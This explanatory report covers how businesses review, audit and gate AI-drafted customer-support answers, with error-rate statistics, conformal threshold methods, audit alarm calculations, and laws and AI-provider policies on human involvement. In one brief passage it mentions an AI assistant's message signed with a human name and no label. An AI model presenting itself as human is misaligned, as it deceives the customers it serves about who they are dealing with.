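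A team can also use a small live test to compare candidate versions. Before T-Tech launched its referral assistant, it gave each of several versions 10% of traffic for nine days, and assessors graded 800 conversations per in-house version. All three in-house versions met T-Tech's 5% limit for critical errors, but Stoianov and colleagues report that their rates ranged from 0.9% to 3.1%. A team that checked only the limit could have chosen a version with more than three times the critical error rate of the best one.

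The main benefit of starting small is that mistakes affect few people. Suppose a shop would send 5,000 automatic answers a week at full scale. At 5% of traffic, it sends 250, and staff can read all of them on the day they go out. If a fault raises the error rate from 1% to 3%, an extra five customers a week get a wrong answer, rather than an extra 100 at full scale.

### How many clean checks are enough?

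As before, if a team checks *n* randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. If it finds an error, the rate may still be low, but the team needs a larger sample to confirm that.

| Error rate the team wants to rule out | Checks needed with no errors | Checks needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
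| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The team should choose the number of checks and permitted errors before it starts. Otherwise it may keep checking until it gets a lucky run. Testing many kinds of tickets also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If ten kinds each have a true error rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the test of 299 checks without an error.

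For the checks that decide whether review can end, the shop should use careful graders who have the policy and the order record in front of them. Using approvals from prior review would take no extra work, but reviewers can approve wrong drafts. If a reviewer catches only half of the errors, 299 approvals in a row show only that the error rate is below 2%.

How much evidence a team needs depends on the error rate it will accept. T-Tech's referral assistant had a critical-error rate of 0.7%, with a margin of error from 0.3% to 1.6%. That was more than enough evidence to meet T-Tech's limit of 5%, but it wouldn't have been enough for a company that required a rate below 1%.

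### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

These sample sizes work when a shop sends every answer of a given kind. With a gate, the shop must also choose a threshold, and a threshold that did well on past tickets may have done so by chance. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that corrects for this.

The team first grades *n* past answers. For each possible threshold, it counts *k*, the number of wrong answers that the gate would have sent. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

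(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the largest acceptable share of tickets that get a wrong answer without review. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. With 999 graded answers and *α* at 2%, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong answers. The chance that a new ticket gets a wrong, unreviewed answer is then no more than 2%. This holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. If they are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, the threshold will simply be so high that the gate sends very little.

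The guarantee is an average over all the samples the team might have graded, so any one threshold can produce an error rate above the target. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to medical images 1,000 times with a target of 10%, the average error was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Many of the individual runs must have slightly exceeded the target.

A shop could also easily misread the 2%, which is a share of all tickets, including those that go to a person. If the gate sends 40% of answers, up to 5% of the answers it sends could be wrong.

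The original method can't directly control the error rate among sent answers, because it works only if raising the threshold never increases the error being measured. Suppose a gate sends 100 answers, five of them wrong, and a higher threshold holds back ten correct ones. Five of the remaining 90 answers are wrong, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.6%.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to this case by adding a correction. If the team picks the lowest threshold at which no more than a share *α* of the sent answers were wrong in its graded sample, then on average, as shares of all tickets,

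wrong answers sent ≤ *α* × answers sent + 2 · max(*α*, 1 − *α*) · E[*K*] / (*n* + 1).

To find *K*, the team removes one graded answer at a time and chooses the threshold again. *K* is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of answers, and E[*K*] is its average over possible samples. Suppose *α* is 5%, *n* is 999 and the gate sends half of the answers. At most about 5.4% of sent answers are wrong if E[*K*] is 1, and at most 6.9% if E[*K*] is 5. The guarantee is weaker when removing one answer shifts the threshold a lot.

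Both results assume that future tickets resemble past ones, a condition called exchangeability. *MultiRisk* (2025) explains it informally as every order of the data points being equally likely. A ticket from next March would have to be as likely to appear among the graded ones as a ticket from last October. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that this may fail in practice and offers a version for data that change. In support, the assumption fails whenever the shop launches a product, because assistants and their scores do worse on unfamiliar questions.

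Once the gate is running, reviewers see only the drafts with low scores, so the shop can't use their grades to judge the answers that go straight to customers. To keep the threshold up to date, the shop also has to grade a random sample of those answers.

### What a weekly audit catches

Suppose a shop sends 5,000 automatic answers a week, and 1% of them are wrong. Staff audit 100 random answers every week and raise an alarm if they find four or more errors. If the error rate stays at 1%, they will raise an alarm in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year.

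If a fault raises the error rate to 3%, the alarm has only about a 35% chance of sounding each week, so it takes 2.8 weeks on average to sound. In that time, about 280 more customers than usual get a wrong answer. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates.

| New error rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average weeks until the alarm | Extra wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
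| 2% | 14% | 7.1 | about 350 |
| 3% | 35% | 2.8 | about 280 |
| 5% | 74% | 1.3 | about 270 |
| 10% | 99% | 1.0 | about 450 |

A rise in the error rate to 2% does more damage before the alarm than a rise to 5%, because it goes unnoticed for much longer. Even after a very large rise, wrong answers can mislead 450 people before anyone notices, since the shop looks at the results only once a week. Counting errors daily would help catch such a rise sooner.

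The figures in the table hold only if auditors notice every error. If they catch half, an error rate of 3% looks like 1.5%. The alarm then sounds in only 6% of weeks, and about 1,560 extra wrong answers go out before it does. An auditor who skims answers, as a tired reviewer skims drafts, is therefore not much use. But auditors have only 100 answers a week to read and no customer waiting, so they have time to open the payment record.

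Checking more answers also helps. With 300 audits a week and an alarm at eight errors, the shop would notice a rise in the error rate to 3% in 68% of weeks, after about 150 extra wrong answers. At $4 per check, the 200 additional audits cost $800 a week. They prevent about 137 wrong answers each time such a fault occurs, which saves about $11,000 if each mistake costs $80. At that price, the larger audit saves at least as much as it costs if such a fault occurs at least once every 14 weeks. If each mistake costs $10, the fault would have to occur at least every 12 days.

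T-Tech audits on a much larger scale. After the referral assistant's launch, assessors reviewed more than 700 consultations a day and found a 12% error rate, compared with 9.3% in the trial before launch. The increase could be an early sign of decline, but it could also be chance, because the trial figure comes from only part of a sample of 747. Stoianov and colleagues also caution that the mix of customers may have changed.

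T-Tech's trial review process is worth copying. Assessors first had to pass an exam, then read randomly chosen conversations without knowing which system had produced them. An error category counted only if at least three of five assessors chose it. A small team can't assign five readers to every ticket, but it can hide the source of each answer and have a second person read the doubtful ones.

After an alarm, most of the affected customers still have the wrong answer. Four errors among 100 audited answers suggest that about 200 of that week's 5,000 were wrong, but the auditors have found only four. If all four relied on one outdated help page, software can list every other answer that used it, and the shop can write to those customers.

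### Auditing each kind of ticket

A single random sample can miss a serious problem with a rare kind of ticket. Suppose 4,500 of the weekly answers are about deliveries, 400 about refunds and 100 about warranties. A random sample of 100 contains only about two warranty answers. If the error rate for warranties jumps from 1% to 20%, the overall rate rises only from 1% to about 1.4%, so the alarm sounds in just 5% of weeks.

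The shop could instead audit 40 delivery answers, 30 refund answers and 30 warranty answers. If two warranty errors set off an alarm, the shop would notice the jump in 99% of weeks. False alarms would be more common, about one every 28 weeks for warranties alone, and the shop would be slower to notice a small change in delivery answers. That is a good trade if a wrong warranty answer costs much more than a wrong delivery answer.

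This sample contains too many warranty answers to represent the whole week, so the shop calculates the overall error rate by multiplying each kind's error rate by that kind's share of all tickets and adding the results. For the same reason, it should keep the random sample separate from answers it picks because they look suspicious. Reading every ticket with an angry follow-up is a good way to find errors, but the error rate among those tickets will be much higher than average.

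### When should review come back?

Audits detect a problem only after customers have received wrong answers. But a shop often knows that something is about to change, so it can resume reviewing answers before they are sent, without waiting for a wrong one to reach a customer.

A new product is the clearest case, because the shop has no graded answers about it. At T-Tech, operators handle topics with few past examples, and the model only makes suggestions until there are enough examples to judge. A policy change can make previously correct answers wrong. On the day a shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, it should resume reviewing answers about returns. It can stop once someone has checked the help pages and reviewers have found no errors in, for example, 59 answers.

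A new model can introduce mistakes even if it is better overall. When Nubank moved its card assistant from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, GPT-5 answered customers without first looking up their data. GPT-4.1 had done the lookup without being told. One added instruction fixed this, and GPT-5 then did better on most measures. Gupta and colleagues now run their full set of tests before changing models. A shop can do the same with a few hundred past tickets, then let the new model answer a small share of tickets at first.

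Other problems come without warning, and the shop has to rely on measurements to notice them. It can track recontact, meaning how often customers get in touch again, for every ticket, but the rate is noisy. Customers made contact again within 48 hours after 28.9% of conversations with T-Tech's referral assistant, compared with 34.1% for the old bot. At 5,000 tickets a week, a rate like that varies by about 1.3 points in either direction by chance. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3% and half of the affected customers come back, recontact goes up by only one point, which is within that range. A rise in recontact is still a good reason to restore review, but a steady rate doesn't show that the answers are right.

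In the system that Borovkov and colleagues describe, software tracks how often operators would accept the AI's steps on each topic, how often they refuse to close a session, how many customers return and how satisfied customers are. If any of these crosses its limit, the software turns off automation for that topic, and operators go back to approving messages and closings. Their decisions provide new training data. After retraining, the team sets a new threshold, and the topic goes through the stage with a human check at closing before full automation resumes.

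Restoring review for one topic at a time also keeps the workload manageable. At six minutes per draft, reviewing all 5,000 answers would take 500 hours a week, and a shop that has reduced its support staff may not have enough people to do it. Reviewing only the 100 warranty answers would take ten hours. The shop should decide in advance who will do this work, or drafts will wait in a long queue once the trigger restores review.

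### Leaving time to reopen a ticket

A customer may discover a mistake long after the answer arrives. Zendesk's default timer locks the ticket by day four, but if a promised refund takes ten days to reach the bank, the customer can't know by then that it has failed. Zendesk allows a timer of up to 28 days, which would cover this case.

Some companies wait much longer than the 48 hours in Zendesk's example rule before they mark a ticket as solved. GitLab gives customers 20 days to reply, according to its *Zendesk Ticket Basics*. It closes the ticket seven days after marking it as solved, and any reply before then reopens it.

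Waiting longer to close a solved ticket adds little work, and it gives auditors more time to find an error while they can still correct it in the same conversation. The team can set the delay by type of problem, such as a few days for a question about opening hours and four weeks for a refund.

Customers should be able to reopen a ticket just by replying, and the reply should go to a person, because the assistant may repeat the answer that failed. The shop can also track how often customers reopen each kind of ticket. If they reopen 2% of delivery tickets but 15% of refund tickets, the auditors can check refund tickets first.

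## What do laws and AI providers' rules require?

Some companies are legally required, or soon will be, to let customers reach a person when they reply to an answer that didn't solve their problem. Other companies may choose to do this.

Laws can impose four duties on a company that automates its support: telling customers that a machine is answering, letting them reach a person, having a person make or review certain decisions, and paying for the harm its wrong answers cause. Most customer service laws impose only the first two, so they don't require anyone to read an ordinary answer before it goes out.

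If an assistant wrongly refuses a refund for the late parcel, review before sending is the only one of the four duties that could stop the refusal from reaching the customer. Labelling the reply "AI assistant" doesn't correct the refusal. A right to speak to a person helps her only if she suspects a mistake and asks for a person, and a right to compensation helps only if she finds out about the mistake and pursues a claim.

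| Rule | Who has to comply | When a person must be available or involved | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Companies with over $500 million in revenue | When a customer asks | 1 January 2027 |
| California, AB 578 | Food delivery platforms | When automated service can't solve the problem | 1 January 2026 |
| New York City proposal | Companies doing business in the city | When a customer asks, with alternatives | Not in force |
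| EU, Article 22 of the GDPR | Organisations that process personal data | For decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | May 2018 |
| EU, Directive 2023/2673 | Companies selling financial services at a distance | When a customer asks before signing, and sometimes afterwards | 19 June 2026 |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Large companies and basic services | When a customer asks | Late December 2026 |

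### California's 15-minute rule

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide and protects customers whose account address is in California.

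A covered company may not present a chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person would probably think the chatbot was human, the company must clearly disclose that it is artificial. A message signed "Sam" with no label, like the one Cursor's AI sent, would likely fall under this rule if the sender is large enough.

During its regular business hours, the company must also give customers a simple way to ask for a person wherever it provides customer service. A menu option or a common phrase such as "agent" is enough. Once a customer asks, the company has to make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day.

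Suppose a large retailer staffs its support from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, and a customer types "agent" into the chat at 5:50 p.m. on Friday. The retailer can try to connect her to a person by 6:05 or arrange to call her at 11 a.m. on Monday. If she first opens the chat at 8 p.m. that Friday, the retailer doesn't have to offer her a person until Monday.

The 15 minutes start at the request and include any time the assistant then spends collecting information before a transfer. If the assistant spends six minutes asking for an order number and a description of the problem, the company has nine minutes left. After the connection, the company must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. Pharmacies also have the option of returning a phone call within one business hour.

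Many tickets fall outside the 15-minute limit because it doesn't apply to requests sent by email, web form or voicemail. The customer with the late parcel wrote to the shop, so even a very large shop could let its assistant answer her without having a person ready to take over within 15 minutes. It is less clear whether she could insist on an appointment within one business day, since the exemption refers only to the 15-minute limit. A cautious company would treat an email that reads "I want to talk to a person" as a request and offer the customer an appointment.

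The law also exempts some large companies. Its definition of "services" leaves out those with a free option and a paid upgrade, so a software company with a free basic plan may be exempt even when it deals with paying customers. Hospitals and credit reporting agencies are largely exempt, as are telephone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's own rules. A company doesn't break the law if it fails to comply because of an emergency, a computer outage or other unforeseen circumstances beyond its control.

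Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't specify whether a company that fails 1,000 customers has committed one violation or 1,000, so the maximum could be $5,000 or nearly $10 million. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so a customer's 40-minute wait doesn't necessarily mean the company committed a violation.

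These requirements don't cover the accuracy of the answers. A company can meet all of them even if its assistant sends wrong answers that no employee has read and a timer closes the tickets two days later.

An earlier California law, AB 578, applies only to food delivery platforms. LegiScan's *CA AB578* (2025) lists it as enacted on 6 October 2025. The law requires platforms to connect a customer to a person when their automated service can't solve the problem, and to refund orders that never arrive or are wrong. When an order doesn't arrive, the refund rule may help the customer more than the right to reach a person, because it limits what the assistant or the employee is allowed to refuse.

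### Do fixed response times make sense?

When the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced AB 1609 in January, the bill required companies to provide a person within five minutes. Zbur told Government Technology that lobbyists had at one point asked for up to an hour, and the compromise was 15 minutes.

The main objection is that demand for support varies too much for a fixed limit. In *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), which discusses the five-minute version, the free-market think tank Reason Foundation accepts that reaching a person can be difficult but calls the time limits too rigid. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which led a coalition of businesses against the bill, argued in its May letter that timing mandates were unnecessary and that it was unclear how the attorney general would measure a "good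 faith effort" (CalChamber, 2026). In June, it added that utilities and other critical services need to put emergencies ahead of routine questions.

Suppose ten employees can each take six requests an hour, and 90 customers ask for a person at a steady rate over one hour. The team serves 60 of them in that hour, and the last to ask waits half an hour. Keeping that wait to 15 minutes would take 12 employees. If the extra two come from the team that reviews AI drafts, fewer people will be left to check the answers other customers get.

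In May, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur wrote that delays can affect access to medicines, health care, travel and utility accounts, and that automated systems often struggle with cases that need judgement. A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the bill. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, supporters were also alarmed at how fast chatbots were displacing workers. A union has a reason to favour a staffing requirement whether or not it improves the answers, though this doesn't make the consumer argument wrong.

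The final text mostly solves the problem of busy hours by letting a company offer an appointment instead of an immediate connection. It also excuses failures during emergencies. But it may be too lenient, because the company, not the customer, chooses between the two options, so it could offer everyone an appointment and never connect anyone within 15 minutes. A call on Monday is nearly useless to a traveller whose card stops working abroad on a Friday night, though it is fine for a customer with a late parcel.

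CalChamber's question about measurement is harder to answer because a prosecutor must not only compare the time of a request with the time of the connection, but also decide whether the company's staffing plan was reasonable. A company that keeps records of its forecasts, staffing levels and actual waits will be able to show good faith much more easily than one that records only its average wait.

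### New York City's proposal

The rule that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed on 20 October 2026 would cover more companies and more technology than California's. According to Sundaram, it would apply to any company that does business in the city. It would cover any support system in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication, including old phone menus as well as AI assistants.

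The city's administration overstates the proposal's novelty by calling it the first of its kind in the country, since California's governor had signed AB 1609 three weeks earlier. However, the city's rule has no revenue limit and covers bad answers in more detail.

New York City's proposed rules would require companies to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a human representative. Failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. This is stricter than California's disclosure rule, which applies only if the customer would probably be misled.

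*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the right to a person would work. If a company offered no way to reach a person, the city would presume the company was breaking the rule unless it showed otherwise. Reaching a person would have to take a single step, such as pressing 0 or typing "agent", and the company would have to estimate the wait. If no employee was free or the queue was unreasonably long, the company could offer one of seven alternatives, such as an email address or a callback within a stated time.

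An anonymous comment on the city's website shows why a modest alternative can be enough. A pharmacy had phoned a customer for information it needed to fill a prescription. When the customer called back, it took more than four minutes of shouting at an AI phone system to leave a message. The customer asked only for a voicemail inbox, not an immediate conversation.

The proposal would also make it a violation to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably give customers irrelevant or erroneous information. One wrong answer about a return period probably wouldn't be a violation, but giving the same wrong answer to 840 customers might be, especially if some of them had complained in the first week. The company could still comply by auditing answers and fixing the help page, without reviewing each draft.

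Companies would have to count, at least once a year, how many automated interactions were resolved without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Brinsa likes the second figure because it is a check on the first, although it has the usual limitations of a recontact rate. If the final rule also lets companies decide what "resolved" means, some will presumably count interactions where the customer simply stopped replying.

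The city cites a 2023 Gartner survey of customers who had used a chatbot to justify the rule. The chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Current assistants are much better than those of 2023, so neither figure is a good guide to their performance. The gap between the figures still supports treating billing disputes differently from routine returns.

Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for a third or later violation. Companies would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed, which could cost far more. If a company wrongly refused 840 refunds of $80, restitution would come to $67,200.

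The city doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal yet. The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, and two days earlier WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) still listed the chatbot rule as proposed. Levine, the commissioner, said the starting date would depend on how many comments came in and that companies would then get a transition period.

The department must complete a long rulemaking process before it can challenge an "unconscionable" practice, meaning one that takes unfair advantage of consumers. A bill introduced on 12 November would remove that requirement, so the department could challenge an especially harmful support system even before it had a rule about chatbots.

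### When a person has to make the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closest to a general requirement for human decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Most support answers don't have a legal or similarly significant effect on the customer. For example, an assistant that tells a customer her parcel will arrive on Thursday hasn't decided anything about her. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect, and the refusal of credit as an example of a similarly significant one. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore probably applies to an AI that closes someone's bank account. A wrongly refused $45 refund is harder to classify because it concerns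 a contractual right but the sum is small and the customer can still claim it.

Article 22's exceptions let a company automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene on request. A bank that relies on consent can therefore close accounts automatically without an employee approving each closure, but it must have an employee who can reverse a closure after a customer contests it.

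A company can't avoid the article by having an employee just click "approve". Under the same guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must actually consider the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud, and found that Uber hadn't shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to grant a loan.

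These rulings make superficial review of support decisions legally risky as well as ineffective. Suppose an AI recommends closing 500 accounts, and an employee approves 499 of them at 20 seconds each. The company may find it hard to show that a person made the decisions, even though the software recorded each approval. The share of deliberately planted errors that the employee catches would be much better evidence of whether the review is meaningful.

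In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would widen the exception that support teams are most likely to use.

Financial companies have an additional duty under Directive 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold at a distance, for example online. EU countries had to apply it from 19 June 2026. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a product, the customer can ask for a person before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The customer has this right even if all the chatbot's answers are correct. As in California, the customer has to ask, and the company doesn't have to check answers for customers who don't.

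Spain's broader customer service law, Law 10/2025, covers large companies and basic services such as energy and telecommunications. It gave companies a year to adapt, until late December 2026. Companies can't rely on automated answers alone, and a customer who asks for a person on the phone should normally reach one within three minutes. Companies must also resolve most complaints within 15 working days, so one that marks a complaint as solved after two days of silence may still have to show that it dealt with the problem.

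The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets prices for life and health insurance, but not ordinary customer support. An assistant that explains how to apply for a loan therefore doesn't need human oversight under the Act, but one that decides whether the customer qualifies probably does. A separate article, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers ordinary support too. It requires that people know they are interacting with an AI unless this is obvious.

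Colorado is introducing a similar distinction between answering questions and making decisions. Draft rules under its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act include "meaningful human review" and would take effect on 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months after the final rules appear.

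The state has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that such a promise doesn't bind future enforcement. This complaint about timing is reasonable, because a company can't hire and train competent reviewers in the few weeks between the final rules and January, but it doesn't show that the decisions are safe without review.

### Who pays for a wrong answer?

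Liability usually comes from older, general law and doesn't depend on whether anyone reviewed the answer. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt under the ordinary rules on negligent misrepresentation, which aren't specific to chatbots. That ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but judges in other countries are likely to favor its reasoning that a company is responsible for information on its own website.

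New York City proposed a similar rule in October. Under the proposal, using or relying on a technology would be no defence to any violation the department enforces, including violations unrelated to customer service. According to Brinsa, three city agencies had already said in September that a company can't escape responsibility for a deceptive statement "because it was generated by a chatbot".

AB 1609 gives customers no right to sue, but it leaves duties under other laws in place. A Californian who loses money because of a wrong answer has to rely on contract or consumer protection law. She can't claim compensation under AB 1609 for waiting an hour to reach someone who could correct the answer.

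Liability is a weak incentive when losses are small, because few customers will pursue an $80 refund. Fines and restitution can correct this if an authority acts for all affected customers at once.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

A company whose assistant runs on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models must also follow the provider's usage policy. These policies are contracts, not laws, but they come closer than any of the customer service laws to requiring human review before an answer goes out.

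Anthropic's September 2025 policy has special requirements for high-risk uses that affect consumers, in areas such as law, health care, insurance and finance. For these uses, a qualified professional must review the AI's advice or recommendations "prior to dissemination or finalization", and the company using the AI must disclose that it does so. Approval by a support employee wouldn't meet the review requirement unless that employee is qualified in the field.

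OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include credit, insurance, housing, employment and medical care. A separate clause forbids tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

The two policies could lead to different results for the same ticket. Suppose a customer asks an insurer's assistant whether her policy covers a burst pipe. The answer could count as insurance advice under Anthropic's wording, so a qualified person should review it before she sees it. OpenAI's policy would most clearly require review of the decision to accept or reject her claim. If she asks only where to find the claim form, neither policy is likely to require review.

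Most retail support falls outside both rules, so a shop can let either provider's model answer questions about delivery dates, returns and lost passwords without review. But a shop that also sells payment plans or extended warranties may get a few tickets that count as finance or insurance. It should identify these by topic before the AI drafts an answer, because a high confidence score doesn't exempt them from review.

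AI providers' policies protect customers only indirectly. A customer who gets unreviewed insurance advice normally can't enforce a contract between the insurer and the AI provider, and the provider may never learn what happened. But the provider can suspend the insurer's access. If a company runs all of its support on one model, losing access could stop every answer, including those that never needed review.
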